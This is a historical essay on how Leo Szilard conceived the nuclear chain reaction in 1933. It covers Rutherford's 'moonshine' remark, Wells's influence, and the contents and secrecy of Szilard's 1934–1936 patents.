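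On Monday 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, head of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge, opened a discussion on transmutation at the British Association's annual meeting in Leicester. He had opened a similar discussion there in 1907, when the elderly Lord Kelvin still refused to believe that elements could change. According to *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), signed only "A. F.", Rutherford now described nitrogen turning into oxygen, beryllium giving off neutrons when bombarded with alpha particles, and neutrons knocking alpha particles out of oxygen and nitrogen. The report calls the neutron "a very powerful weapon of research". A few sentences later, it warns anyone looking for a source of power in transmutation that "such expectations are the merest moonshine".

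*The Times* printed the fullest wording of Rutherford's reason the next day, and Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on a physics blog, reprints it. He said that a single proton might release far more energy than it carried, but that on average one could not expect to gain energy this way. He was talking about Cockcroft and Walton's experiments on lithium, in which each successful hit turned 0.7 MeV into about 17. If one proton in a million scored such a hit, which is a generous assumption, a million protons would carry in 700,000 MeV and release 17, or about one part in 40,000. The other protons lose their energy to the target's electrons and only warm it. Firing more protons does not help, because the energy put in and the energy released grow in proportion.

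Newspapers soon shortened Rutherford's argument to its last word, "moonshine". A cable in New Zealand's Ashburton Guardian, *Splitting the Atom* (1933), reports that experiments had proved the hope of releasing the energy of nature "to be moonshine", and doesn't mention the protons. An American version, which Korenič Tratnik quotes, is more careful than either British one. In it Rutherford says only that nobody can use atomic energy with present means and knowledge. Szilard remembered him as dismissing anyone who talked of releasing atomic energy "on an industrial scale", a phrase that is in none of these reports. The closest wording is in A. S. Eve's biography of Rutherford (1939), where Rutherford says that control of atomic energy for commercial use was not likely ever to come.

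Some historians doubt that Rutherford believed his own dismissal of atomic energy. According to Backreaction, John Jenkin argued in 2011 that Rutherford knew neutrons might open a way to it and talked it down, hoping to delay a terrible weapon. If so, he kept quiet out of fear, as Szilard did. But his argument about protons was sound, and he could have made it without a hidden motive. In the same lecture he also praised the neutron as a research tool, which seems odd if he wanted to discourage people from studying it. Szilard took Rutherford's remark at face value, and it annoyed him. He reportedly said that an expert is someone who tells you what can't be done.

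### How a neutron escapes the objection

A neutron has no charge, so it loses almost no energy to the electrons in a target, and nearly every neutron in a large enough piece of material will eventually enter a nucleus. Neutrons therefore avoid the problem that makes protons so inefficient. This alone does not yield a net gain of energy, because producing neutrons takes so much energy.

Knocking one neutron out of beryllium takes on the order of ten thousand alpha particles of 5 MeV each, or about 50,000 MeV in total. If the neutron then enters a nucleus and sets off a reaction that releases 17 MeV, the energy released is about 1/3,000 of the energy used. This ratio is better than the one for protons, but Rutherford would still have called the idea of getting power this way moonshine.

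Now let the reaction also release neutrons. With a multiplication factor of k, the total number of reactions that follow from one starting neutron is

1 + k + k² + k³ + …

and for any k below 1 this adds up to 1/(1 − k). With k at 0.9 the total is ten reactions, worth 170 MeV. To earn back the 50,000 MeV the chain would need about 3,000 reactions, and so a k of about 0.9997. Just short of 1, in other words, the answer to Rutherford is still no.

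If every reaction releases two new neutrons and none are lost, the experimenter has to supply only the first neutron, and the number of reactions doubles with each generation. After twelve generations there have been 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2,048 = 4,095 reactions, which release about 70,000 MeV, enough to recover the energy used to produce the first neutron. Each later generation roughly doubles the total.

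Rutherford's calculation for protons was still correct, but it did not apply to the kind of reaction Szilard had thought of. As he remembered it, he needed an element "which is split by neutrons" and which gives out two neutrons when it absorbs one. Such an element could sustain a chain reaction "if assembled in sufficiently large mass", a condition that was the beginning of the idea of critical mass. The nuclei that physicists had split by 1933 were light ones, such as lithium, and nobody, including Szilard, was thinking of a heavy nucleus breaking in two.

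Chemists had studied chain reactions since Max Bodenstein's work on hydrogen and chlorine in 1913. In these, one molecule's reaction leaves behind a fragment that sets off the next. Szilard's friend Michael Polanyi had worked on them in Berlin, at an institute a short walk from Szilard's room. Szilard mentions the chemical version only as something that occurred to him later, when he was looking for a chemist to back him, and he adds that it "doesn't resemble a nuclear chain reaction". He seems to understate the resemblance. It was close enough to give him the name, which gives at least some support to Chemistry World's view that the idea came out of an exchange between disciplines.

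### The traffic light

The most famous part of the story is where it happened. In the long account, Szilard is walking through London, thinking about Rutherford's remark, when he stops for a red light on "Southampton Road". The light turns green, and the idea comes to him as he crosses. The short account includes the walk and Rutherford's "moonshine" remark but not the traffic light.

Rhodes opens his book with this scene and dates it to Tuesday 12 September 1933, the day *The Times* printed its report. He adds that a trace of rain had fallen overnight and that drizzle would come in the afternoon. Szilard gave neither the exact date nor the weather, and in the long account he places the scene around the time of the British Association meeting, "which must have been August or September or October 1933".

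Other writers date the idea later. Lanouette says that it came "after a week or two". The historian Lisa Jardine, in *The man who dreamed of the atom bomb*, a BBC talk, says that Szilard told the story in two ways. In one he had the idea as soon as he read *The Times*, and in the other he fretted over the problem for weeks in his hotel room and solved it in early October. She prefers October, partly because Szilard said that a heavy cold had kept him from going to the lecture, but she acknowledges that this is surmise. Perutz thinks Szilard most likely read the report in *Nature*. That report did not appear until 16 September, which would rule out Rhodes's date. Szilard says he read it "in the newspapers", though, and the notes attached to his typescript cite *Nature*, which may be where the suggestion began.

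The earliest firm date is 12 March 1934, when Szilard applied for a patent. Accounts of anything earlier depend on memory. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that the timing is disputed but accepts that Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction more than five years before the news of fission. That seems right. The exact day matters only for judging what prompted the idea. If it came in a flash on the morning of 12 September, Rutherford's remark was nearly the whole cause, but if it took three weeks of thought, other influences, including the novel, could have contributed.

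The place is also uncertain. Rhodes places Szilard at the crossing where Southampton Row passes Russell Square. UC San Diego's *Szilard and the Idea of a new bomb*, an online exhibit from the university that holds his papers, places him several hundred yards south, at High Holborn, but notes that nobody knows the exact spot. Scientific American's *Leo Szilárd, a traffic light and a slice of nuclear history* describes him arriving at the light straight from Rutherford's lecture, but the lecture took place the day before in Leicester, about ninety miles away. Lanouette wonders whether British traffic lights, which show red and amber together before they turn green, gave Szilard the idea of one thing running into another, though he calls this his own conjecture.

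Szilard's memory for detail was poor. In the short account he dates the publication of *The World Set Free* to 1933, nineteen years too late. In the long one he puts Brissago in Italy (it is in Switzerland), and says he left Germany a few days after the Reichstag fire of 27 February, but then describes a train he caught close to 1 April. A more telling slip is his remark that Wells had placed the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, "the year in which it actually occurred". The Joliot-Curies announced it in early 1934, so Szilard had moved a real event to the year Wells had chosen.

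If the novel changed one date in Szilard's account, it may have changed other details too. Wells's Holsten, like Szilard, walks alone through London in 1933, thinking about the release of atomic energy. Szilard was in London that autumn and always liked to think while walking, so the likeness is probably chance. But he told the story after Hiroshima, when he had known for fifteen years how well the novel matched his life, and nobody can now separate what he remembered from what he had come to think made a good story.

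In the version Rhodes quotes, Szilard crosses the street, says that the idea never left him, and then says that it might be possible to release energy on an industrial scale "and construct atomic bombs". In the typescripts, those words about bombs belong to the short account, which has no street crossing. The long account describes the moment at the light, but mentions only a chain reaction there. Someone joined the two passages, probably when Szilard's widow, Gertrud Weiss Szilard, and Kathleen Winsor prepared the recollections for publication in 1968. The joined version is a better scene than Szilard left, but it moves the idea of the bomb, and Wells's name for it, to the street crossing.

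### Wells or Rutherford?

Herbert Anderson, who worked with Szilard and Enrico Fermi at Columbia University in 1939, asked in *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974) what had prepared Szilard to invent the chain reaction. He wrote, "The simple, albeit incomplete, answer is that he had read H. G. Wells." Anderson thought that Wells's idea of speeding up the release of atomic energy would have excited Szilard, who would have kept thinking about it until he saw what to do with it.

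There is more evidence for Wells's influence than Anderson gives. When Szilard was asked, in effect, why he stayed in physics, he began with the novel. Lanouette reports that his first reaction to the idea of the chain reaction was "H. G. Wells, here we come." A letter Szilard wrote in 1934, within months of the idea, is much better evidence than anything from 1960. In it he wrote that on the industrial use of the new physics "the forecast of the writers" might prove more accurate than that of the scientists. Someone who already half expected atomic energy would be quicker than most to take the word "moonshine" as a challenge.

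But the letter shows what Szilard thought of Wells after he had the idea of the chain reaction, which gave him a reason to take the novel seriously that he had lacked in 1932. Anderson pictures a man turning Wells's idea over and over, but Szilard says he had stopped thinking about the book. "H. G. Wells, here we come" is likewise a response to an idea he already had. Lanouette puts the events in the right order in his 1992 biography, where he writes that the novel took on "a grave new meaning" once Szilard had seen how a chain reaction would work. He reprints the sentence in *Parallels with William Lanouette's Work*, a list of passages that he accuses another author of borrowing. The change may have come even later, since in another passage of his recollections, which Korenič Tratnik quotes, Szilard says that everything Wells predicted "appeared suddenly real to me" only in 1939, after the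 news of fission.

The case for Rutherford's influence is simpler. His remark comes immediately before the idea in every version of the story, and it identified a definite obstacle, which the novel did not. Wells's professor says that nobody knows how to hasten the release of atomic energy, which gives an inventor nowhere to start. Rutherford, at least in *The Times*, says that each hit releases more energy than the particle supplied but that too few particles hit. Put that way, it is an engineering problem of the sort Szilard had spent ten years writing patents on. Szilard also liked proving experts wrong. Perutz thinks the lecture changed the course of Szilard's life, and Szilard gives it the same place in his own account.

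Many people read about Rutherford's speech that week, however, and as far as anyone knows only Szilard thought of a chain reaction, so neither Rutherford's remark nor the novel can be the whole explanation. Szilard could not have had the idea without the neutron, which had been discovered eighteen months earlier. He also knew about chain reactions in chemistry, had no job, and, unlike most nuclear physicists, saw physics as a source of machines. If he had not read the newspaper report, he might well have come to the idea a little later, prompted by another expert's confident remark.

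Wells's novel seems to have influenced what Szilard did with the idea of a chain reaction. Szilard says that he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read the novel, and that this was why he wanted his patent kept secret. It is harder to believe that the book gave him the idea, because he denies it.

Szilard's idea required an element that would emit two neutrons when it absorbed one, but he "didn't see at the moment" how to find one among the 92 elements or what experiments to do.

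## What the 1934 patent described

The Joliot-Curies' announcement of artificial radioactivity in early 1934 gave Szilard a way to look for his element. If a neutron changed a nucleus, the product would often be radioactive, and a Geiger counter would detect it. He applied for a British patent on 12 March 1934, some months before his first experiment in nuclear physics.

### Two patents with one title

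The March application, No. 7840, covered both the making of radioactive elements and the chain reaction. In his introduction to the patents in Szilard's collected works, which Wellerstein quotes on Restricted Data, Julius Tabin explains that Szilard took out the part on chain reactions, rewrote it and filed it separately so that he could assign it to the Admiralty and keep it secret. Szilard filed the new version on 28 June 1934 as Provisional Specification 19157, *Improvements in or relating to the transmutation of chemical elements*. He filed an addition on 4 July and a complete specification on 9 April 1935.

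The Patent Office accepted the patent in March 1936 but did not publish it, as No. 630,726, until late September 1949. President Truman had announced the first Soviet atomic test a few days earlier, but Wellerstein doubts the two events were connected, since no patent office could act that quickly.

The rest of the March application led to patent 440,023, which has the same title and was never secret. The two patents are easy to confuse, and the American Nuclear Society treats the March application simply as the start of the chain reaction patent. Patent 440,023 is about making radioactive elements with neutrons. In the American counterpart, *Process of Producing Radio-Active Elements* (1939), Szilard proposes firing deuterons, the nuclei of heavy hydrogen, at a target containing lithium. The target gives off neutrons, which make the atoms of a surrounding layer radioactive.

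Szilard also worked out how to collect the radioactive product. A radioactive iodine atom is chemically the same as an ordinary one, so a chemist cannot normally separate them. But if the iodine is part of a compound, an atom that captures a neutron breaks loose from its molecule, and the chemist can collect the loose atoms. Szilard and T. A. Chalmers showed in 1934 that this works, and the method is still named after them.

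Szilard filed his patent application 13 days before Enrico Fermi reported, on 25 March 1934, that neutrons make stable elements radioactive. But the Joliot-Curies had already suggested in *Nature* on 10 February that neutrons might do so. After the war, British officials cited this suggestion in declining to buy the rights to Szilard's patent.

Gene Dannen, an independent historian who specialises in Szilard, argued with Wellerstein about both patents in the comments on Restricted Data. Dannen claimed, among other things, that patent 440,023 also covers nuclear fusion, the joining of light nuclei. Wellerstein was not sure that Szilard meant anything different there from the other collisions he described.

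Szilard's undated draft *Transmutation of chemical elements* supports Dannen. It explains that a deuteron fired into cold gas usually loses its energy to electrons, which is the waste that made Rutherford pessimistic. If the whole gas is hot enough, however, the electrons keep returning energy to the nuclei, which keep colliding until some react. Szilard thought a fraction of a second would be enough, and proposed heating heavy hydrogen or lithium hydride by discharging an electric condenser through it. This is the principle of thermonuclear fusion, a second answer to Rutherford that needs no chain reaction.

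### Chains of ordinary neutrons

The passage in the March 1934 application that comes closest to the later bomb concerns "pure neutron chains", which ordinary single neutrons sustain on their own. Szilard wrote that such a chain needs a "metastable" element, meaning one whose nucleus weighs more than the parts it could break into. Such a nucleus would release energy if it broke, but for some reason it stays together. "Elements like uranium and thorium are examples of such metastable elements," he wrote, because they emit alpha particles. Other elements might be metastable without showing it.

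The passage is not in the published patent, but it is in Szilard's draft. He must have written at least part of that draft after March 1934, because in it he discusses how certain elements capture very slow neutrons, an effect that Fermi's group discovered in October 1934.

Read literally, Szilard's definition covers fission, since a uranium nucleus splits into parts that weigh less than the whole. But it also covers nearly every nucleus in the heavier half of the periodic table, and most of those do not split when a neutron enters them. Alpha emission does not identify the right nuclei either, because many alpha emitters are useless for a chain reaction. In the draft, Szilard imagined a neutron striking a metastable nucleus and knocking out another neutron, not breaking the nucleus in half. What remains is still the same element, though it may break up further.

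Szilard's favourite candidate in 1934 was beryllium. He could not tell from its radioactivity whether it was metastable, as it has none, but he could compare published masses. On the figure that the American physicist Kenneth Bainbridge had measured, a beryllium-9 nucleus was heavy enough to fall apart into two alpha particles and a neutron. Szilard supposed that a passing neutron might set this off. One neutron would then go in and two come out:

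Be-9 + n → Be-8 + n + n

The beryllium-8 left over breaks into two alpha particles almost at once.

Wellerstein points out that, by modern mass values, the reaction absorbs about 1.67 MeV instead of releasing energy. It therefore cannot sustain a chain. A neutron with 5 MeV could cause at most two such reactions, and after that none of the neutrons would have enough energy to cause another.

The mistake came from the published masses. Szilard later blamed the value for helium, whose nucleus is the alpha particle, while Dannen says the beryllium value was also wrong. Beryllium-9 is only 0.0017 atomic mass units lighter than two alpha particles and a neutron. Because helium counts twice in the sum, a helium mass too low by one part in 4,700 is enough to make splitting beryllium appear to release energy when it actually absorbs it.

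Szilard helped find the error himself. In 1934 he and six others fired X-rays at beryllium and raised the voltage until neutrons came out. In *Biographical Data and List of Publications of Leo Szilard*, he puts the threshold at about 1.5 MeV and well below 2 MeV. This agrees with the modern value of 1.67 MeV because both are the energy needed to remove one neutron from beryllium, whatever supplies it. The result helped the physicist Hans Bethe revise the mass of helium, and beryllium turned out to be stable.

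### The doublet chain

In the patent as accepted, Szilard relied mostly on a stranger scheme, which he called a doublet chain. It uses two elements and two kinds of neutral particle, the ordinary neutron, n, and a pair of neutrons stuck together, n₂, now called a dineutron. A carbon nucleus keeps one neutron of the pair and lets the other go:

C-12 + n₂ → C-13 + n

The freed neutron enters a beryllium nucleus, picks up a partner and leaves as a new pair, which can enter another carbon nucleus:

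Be-9 + n → Be-8 + n₂

Together, the two steps move one neutron from beryllium to carbon. Removing it from beryllium takes 1.67 MeV and adding it to carbon releases 4.95 MeV, so each round yields about 3.3 MeV.

Each round of the reaction would release a sixtieth of the energy of one fission. Because the nuclei are much lighter than uranium, the difference by weight is only about fivefold, and Wellerstein calculates that a round would still release some 330,000 times as much energy as a molecule of TNT. The materials would have made an excellent fuel if the dineutron had existed, but two neutrons do not stay together. Physicists first reported seeing a pair leave a nucleus together, for an instant, in 2012. By April 1935 Szilard was also counting on a group of four neutrons, the tetraneutron.

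Even if the dineutron existed, the chain could not grow, because each round uses up one pair of neutrons and makes one pair. Its multiplication factor would be 1 at most, and lower in practice because some particles are always lost. Szilard knew this. In his draft he proposed mixing in a third element, a "multiplicator", that would split pairs into two separate neutrons or give off extra neutrons when struck, but he did not know of an element that would do this.

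Szilard described another chain in the draft, in which neutrons alternate with gamma rays. One element captures a neutron and emits two gamma rays, each of which knocks a neutron out of another nucleus. The energies are reasonable, since neutron capture usually releases several MeV and 1.67 MeV is enough to free a neutron from beryllium. But a gamma ray in beryllium is hundreds of times more likely to hit an electron than to free a neutron, so almost all the energy would end up as heat, which is nearly the same objection Rutherford had raised to protons.

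### The critical thickness

In the patent, Szilard worked out how large a piece of material would have to be for a chain of ordinary neutrons to sustain itself. This part has held up best, and it does not depend on any particular element.

He imagined a hollow ball with a thick wall of the material and a weak source of neutrons in the middle. A neutron that enters the wall bounces from nucleus to nucleus, covering an average distance a between collisions. It takes f collisions, on average, to produce one new neutron. Let s be the density of neutrons at a distance r from the centre. In a steady state, the neutrons that drift out of any region must balance the ones that the chain makes there, and this gives

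D × d²(rs)/dr² + A × rs = 0,

where D is a measure of how quickly neutrons spread and A of how quickly they multiply. The solution is a sine wave. If the ball is large and its outer surface bare, the neutron density falls to about zero at the outside, while at the inner face it is level. That is a quarter of a wave, so the critical thickness l is a quarter of the wavelength:

l = (π/2) × √(D/A) = (π/2) × a × √(f/3).

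If a neutron travels 5 centimetres between collisions and 12 collisions produce one extra neutron, the critical thickness is 15.7 centimetres. The thickness doubles if 48 collisions are needed, and it is infinite if collisions never produce an extra neutron.

Szilard wrote that in a wall just short of the critical thickness, the chain dies out, but only after multiplying the neutrons from the source a thousandfold or more. He drew a power plant around such a ball, with pumps that drive water or mercury through the hot material to a boiler. If the wall is thicker than the critical value, he wrote, "we can produce an explosion". A jacket of water or lead would reduce the critical thickness by reflecting neutrons.

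In a list of queries that reached Szilard through his draughtsman in April 1935, the patent examiner asked how large numbers of neutrons could pour out of a surface where their density was supposed to be zero. They can because the flow depends on how steeply the density falls towards the surface. But the zero is only an approximation, as the examiner half suspected, and it makes the calculated critical size too large. For a solid ball, the same equation gives a critical radius of π × a × √(f/3), where a is the distance a neutron travels between collisions and f is the number of collisions needed to yield an extra neutron. With modern figures for uranium-235, about 3.6 centimetres for a and roughly three for f, the radius is 11 centimetres and the mass some 105 kilograms, about twice the true critical mass.

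It is still a good result for a process that nobody had observed. But knocking a neutron out of beryllium with alpha particles takes about 50,000 MeV, so a power plant that started its chains this way would get back less than a tenth of the energy put in, assuming a thousandfold chain that released 3.3 MeV a step. To do better, Szilard would have had to bring the wall much nearer to the critical thickness, which was impossible without an element that multiplied neutrons.

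### Wellerstein and Dannen on the bomb

The Nuclear Weapon Archive calls Szilard's filing of 4 July 1934 a patent application "for the atomic bomb" and Szilard the bomb's legally recognised inventor. But Wellerstein writes on Restricted Data that the patent describes "definitely not a bomb, and not really a reactor". He finds the beginnings of a correct idea among many wrong ones, and thinks a sensible reader in 1934 could have taken Szilard for something of a crank. The Nuclear Museum's profile of Szilard follows Wellerstein in noting that parts of the patent were wrong.

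Dannen objects that Wellerstein has missed what is in the patent. It describes a critical size and an explosion above that size, and it suggests three elements, uranium, beryllium and bromine. "That is how a nuclear weapon works," Dannen writes.

Dannen has the better argument about the explosion, at least as far as the patent's wording goes. Wellerstein's post does not discuss the patent's sentence about an explosion. When Dannen quotes it to him, he replies that Szilard had no good reason to believe it, which is different from saying that the patent contains no bomb. The sentence also follows from Szilard's equation for any element that releases more neutrons than it absorbs. Wellerstein made much the same point to the researcher Katja Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (Grace 2014), saying that the patent amounts to a conditional statement that a chain reaction would follow if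 such a reaction exists.

But nothing that Szilard named on good grounds met the condition. The doublet chain has no critical thickness, because it makes no extra neutrons. Beryllium absorbs energy, and bromine does not sustain a chain either. Wellerstein points out that a bomb has to release its energy before it flies apart, and that Szilard had no figures for the speed of his reactions. In the draft, Szilard allows that some of the gamma rays in his mixed chain might be delayed by as long as the half-life of a radioactive element, which would prevent an explosion. So the patent contains the principle of a bomb, but nobody could have built one from it.

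The dispute over uranium is harder to settle because it depends so much on why Szilard mentioned it. Wellerstein calls the mention a coincidence. He says uranium was on the list because it emits alpha particles, which has nothing to do with whether it can sustain a chain reaction. He accuses Dannen of picking the correct guesses out of "the swamp of wrongness" and holding Szilard to a softer standard than Fermi. Dannen answers that Fermi was wrong about uranium too. When Fermi bombarded it in 1934, he thought he had made new, heavier elements, and he named two of them in his Nobel lecture, but he had been looking at fragments of split uranium. Dannen thinks Szilard's real mistake was trusting his colleagues, because if he had tested uranium himself, he would have looked for neutrons and found them.

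Wellerstein seems right about the reasoning. Szilard's test picked out thorium as readily as uranium, and thorium on its own cannot sustain a chain reaction. In the July 1934 filing, uranium appears in a different part, as a metal that gives off X-rays when fast electrons hit it. Dannen's counterfactual is still plausible, because a search could have included uranium without a good reason.

Wellerstein and Dannen also disagree about why the March passage on uranium was dropped. Wellerstein infers from Tabin's introduction that Szilard removed it. Dannen suspects that a patent examiner was responsible, and says that chains of ordinary neutrons still appear in the complete specification of April 1935, as reproduced in the collected works. Wellerstein, however, quotes a line from the complete specification in which Szilard says it is "essential" for two kinds of neutron to take part. If Szilard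 meant this to apply to every chain, his account had become less accurate over the year. The official file might show who made the changes, but the British government could not find it when Dannen asked for it.

Dannen is more persuasive when he defends Szilard against the word "crank". In a 1920 talk, Rutherford had suggested that neutrons and heavier neutral particles might exist, so the dineutron was respectable speculation. Wellerstein agrees, but finds it odd to seek a patent on it. The beryllium reaction should have released energy, according to the atomic masses that everyone was using. The physicists who brushed Szilard aside had not read his applications, so the errors in them cannot have been the reason. Dannen thinks that they did not believe in atomic energy. Wellerstein also dislikes the vague phrase "efficient particles", but Dannen says that a good patent is as broad as its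 author can make it.

### The patent beside the novel

Very little of this could have come from Wells. His bomb has no neutrons or critical size and burns for months, whereas Szilard's wall would explode as soon as it was thick enough.

Uranium appears in both the novel and the patent for a similar reason, since its decay shows that it holds energy it can release. But Wells took that idea from Soddy, and by 1934 any physicist knew it, so Szilard did not need the novel to learn it.

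The closest match between the novel and the patent is the idea of using manufactured radioactivity as fuel. Wells's chemist solves the problem of "inducing radio-activity in the heavier elements" (quoted by the American Nuclear Society), and the novel's engines and bombs run on the decay of an artificial element. Szilard also wanted to store energy this way. In the draft, he surrounds his ball with a layer that the escaping neutrons make radioactive, so that its atoms release the energy later as heat. He may have remembered Wells here, but the Joliot-Curies are a more obvious source. The draft opens by referring to experiments like theirs, in which charged particles had made light elements radioactive.

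The scale of Szilard's plans may also reflect Wells's influence, but Szilard had drawn up machines in much the same way before he read *The World Set Free*. He had already applied for a patent on a cyclotron and, with Einstein, patented a pump for liquid metals. In 1934, other physicists working with neutrons wanted to know what happened to the nucleus, while Szilard was designing boilers. Wellerstein thinks Szilard stood apart because he tried to turn the new physics directly into industrial and perhaps military technology. A reader of the novel would have had a picture of where that might lead.

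## Raising money and keeping the secret, 1934–1938

Five days after filing the March 1934 application, Szilard wrote to Sir Hugo Hirst, head of the General Electric Company, a British electrical manufacturer (not the American firm of the same name). Hirst was on holiday in Cannes, and Szilard sent the letter, dated 17 March, to his hotel with a few pages of Wells's *The World Set Free*. The letter is in Szilard's correspondence with the firm, General Electric Company (1934).

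Szilard recommended the first three paragraphs of the chapter "The New Source of Energy", where Wells describes Holsten's discovery in 1933, and warned that the rest of the book was "rather boring". "Of course, all this is moonshine," he wrote, borrowing Rutherford's word, but "the forecast of the writers may prove to be more accurate" than that of the scientists on the industrial uses of the new physics. He said physicists had conclusive arguments why nobody could yet create new sources of energy, but he thought they might "miss the point".

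The letter supports part of what Szilard said in 1960. Within six months of having the idea, he was contrasting Wells with Rutherford, as he did in his recollections. But in 1960 he remembered the novel as vivid up to the destruction of the cities, whereas in 1934 he called everything except the discovery boring. That may not have been his real opinion. He wanted money from a manufacturer, so he had good reason to leave out the chapters in which atomic engines ruin the old industries and atomic bombs destroy London.

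### Artificial radium

Szilard then talked to A. H. Railing at the company's head office. In April Railing reminded him that they had left the matter vague, and that Szilard was to come back when he could be more definite. By 18 June Szilard had a definite but much smaller proposal. He wanted to discuss making artificial substitutes for radium for medical use, an idea drawn from the part of his March application unrelated to chain reactions.

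C. C. Paterson, who directed the company's research laboratories, turned down Szilard's scheme for radium substitutes on 27 July. Szilard had not offered the laboratories a chain reaction. Paterson thought the specification contained nothing really new and doubted that the patent would be of practical value even if it could be upheld.

When Szilard asked for reasons, Paterson wrote that the process would yield at most one alpha particle for every 10¹³ particles a machine fired, so producing an alpha-particle current of 10⁻¹² ampere would take several thousand kilowatts. His arithmetic is correct. An alpha particle carries two units of charge, so that current is about 3 million alpha particles a second, as many as less than a tenth of a milligram of radium emits. To produce it, the machine would have to fire 3 × 10¹⁹ particles a second, a current of 5 amperes, which takes 5,000 kilowatts at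 a million volts.

Szilard replied, correctly, that the company's figure of one radioactive atom per 10¹³ particles was too low by a factor of between 10⁷ and 10¹⁰. Beryllium gives off roughly one neutron for every ten thousand alpha particles of 5 MeV. If a surrounding layer catches most of the neutrons, that makes about one radioactive atom per 10⁴ particles, a billion times the company's figure. No machine in 1934 could fire particles of that energy in quantity, so a real plant would have yielded less, but Szilard's range allowed for that.

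Paterson had also wrongly written that the Joliot-Curies discovered disintegration by neutrons. They had used alpha particles, whereas Fermi used neutrons and published after Szilard had filed. Szilard pointed this out, and on 1 October the company conceded that "you are right and we are wrong" and apologised, but kept to its decision.

The quarrel mattered to Szilard because he had larger plans, as he explained in a reply dated 14 August. He may never have sent it, since he answered the same letter again on 5 September in milder terms. He wrote that he had discussed with Railing applications of nuclear physics that went far beyond radium. If he were wrong about radium by even a factor of ten, he would have no right to claim the company's full attention for these other applications, "as I intend to do". He had discussed only radium with Paterson because he could prove every statement about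 it from published experiments, and he had no experiments to cite for the chain reaction.

Secrecy was another obstacle. Szilard had suggested passing on further ideas through a third party at a university, but Paterson preferred him to patent them first so that both sides could discuss them freely. A month earlier, Szilard had filed a separate patent application for the chain reaction so that he could keep it secret.

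### Blackett, Weizmann and 92 elements

Physicists were no easier to persuade. In *England 1933* Szilard recalls that neither G. P. Thomson nor Patrick Blackett, both later Nobel laureates, showed any enthusiasm when he mentioned the chain reaction. He told Blackett that somebody ought to get a piece of beryllium large enough to show whether it could sustain a chain reaction. Beryllium was very expensive and almost unobtainable. "You will have no luck with such fantastic ideas in England," Blackett answered, adding that a Russian physicist who went to his government might get everything he needed. It can't have helped that Szilard was a relative unknown among nuclear physicists, as OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an American government profile, describes him.

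Szilard then decided to test all 92 elements. He thought this "a rather boring task", so he planned to have apparatus built and hire somebody to work through them one by one. Since physicists were not interested, he tried a chemist, Chaim Weizmann, who was also the leader of the Zionist movement. Weizmann understood him and asked how much he needed. Szilard said £2,000, which was then about $10,000. Weizmann consulted Michael Polanyi, by now in Manchester, who thought the experiment should be done, but Szilard heard nothing more. He next saw Weizmann in a Washington hotel in late 1945, a few months after Hiroshima. Weizmann seemed terribly happy to see him, and said he had tried to get the £2,000 but couldn't.

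In the summer of 1934 Szilard found a way to work without the money. St Bartholomew's Hospital in London made little use of its radium while people were on holiday, and the director of its physics department let him borrow it if he worked with a member of staff, T. A. Chalmers. They put 150 milligrams of radium near 25 grams of beryllium and surrounded both with 100 cubic centimetres of ethyl iodide, a liquid containing iodine. If gamma rays from the radium knocked neutrons out of the beryllium, the neutrons should make the iodine radioactive. The iodine did become radioactive, with an activity that halved every 30 minutes and was at first more than 15 times as strong as when they left the beryllium out.

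At a conference in London that autumn, McLennan, Grimmett and colleagues reported repeating the experiment with iodine itself (*Discussion*, 1935). Their counter initially recorded 314 counts a minute with beryllium and 45 without it. Szilard later said that his two months at the hospital made his name in nuclear physics at Oxford, though not at Cambridge. Oxford offered him a fellowship at its Clarendon Laboratory.

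In June 1935 Szilard wrote to Professor Singer, an acquaintance, asking again for help in raising money, and for the first time he put the danger before the profits. He needed about £1,000 a year for one or two years to pay two assistants and buy equipment. He had noticed "certain anomalies" in his experiments, and thought there was a fifty-fifty chance that they would lead to an industrial revolution. But he wrote that the uses for war were closer than the peaceful ones. He warned that physicists in Britain and America would have to take care about what they published, and that most people would think this premature "until it will be too late to take any action". In another version of the letter he wanted to keep the patents secret and perhaps to form "something like a conspiracy" of the scientists in the field, which was close to what he would try to organise in 1939.

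### The War Office and the Admiralty

In his best-known statement about Wells and the patent, Szilard said in 1960 that he had not wanted the patent to become public because he knew what a chain reaction would mean, "and I knew it because I had read H ...". Only the government could keep a patent secret, so he gave it to the Admiralty.

Assigning the patents took Szilard nearly two years. In 1936 he described the stages in correspondence with John Cockcroft (Royal Society Mond Laboratory, 1936). In March 1934 he had thought he could assign the patents to the Cavendish Laboratory, an idea he later considered foolish. After Fermi's discovery he talked to Mark Oliphant, a physicist there, realised that this would not work, and turned to the government. Bowstead (1935), the draughtsman who prepared his drawings, listed five patent applications that Szilard had filed between May and September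 1934.

The War Office had already said once that it was not interested before Szilard's representatives arranged for him to explain his ideas in person. On 27 September 1935 he met the Director of Radiological Research at the Research Department in Woolwich. On 8 October Coombes (1935), the Director of Artillery, wrote that the department saw "no reason to keep the specification secret" as far as it was concerned. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes this as the rejection of an offer to hand over the chain reaction patent. But Coombes wrote only about secrecy and did not identify the specification, so he may have meant a different one.

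The same site dates the Admiralty's acceptance to February 1936. That fits the catalogue of Szilard's papers in the Online Archive of California, where his correspondence with the Admiralty's Director of Naval Contracts begins in 1936. The acceptance came just in time, because the Patent Office accepted the specification in March and would normally have published it. Perrin (1949), an official at the Ministry of Supply, confirmed that the Admiralty had asked for the secrecy under Section 30 of the Patents and Designs Acts. He also told Szilard that the patent, which the Admiralty had kept secret for 13 years, was legally invalid because it relied on isotopes for which there was still no evidence.

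Szilard had also offered the government his other patents, and told Cockcroft he had made it clear that he was not asking for payment. The government declined the patent on making radioactive elements with neutrons, which was published under his name.

Wellerstein suspects the secrecy had a second purpose. In his interview with Grace, he says that secret patents were unusual at the time, and that by insisting on one, Szilard made sure technical and security officials would examine his idea closely. Szilard hoped they would then pay for research. On this view, the secret patent was another advertisement, aimed at the government instead of industry. Wellerstein adds that Szilard did not think a patent would stop the Germans.

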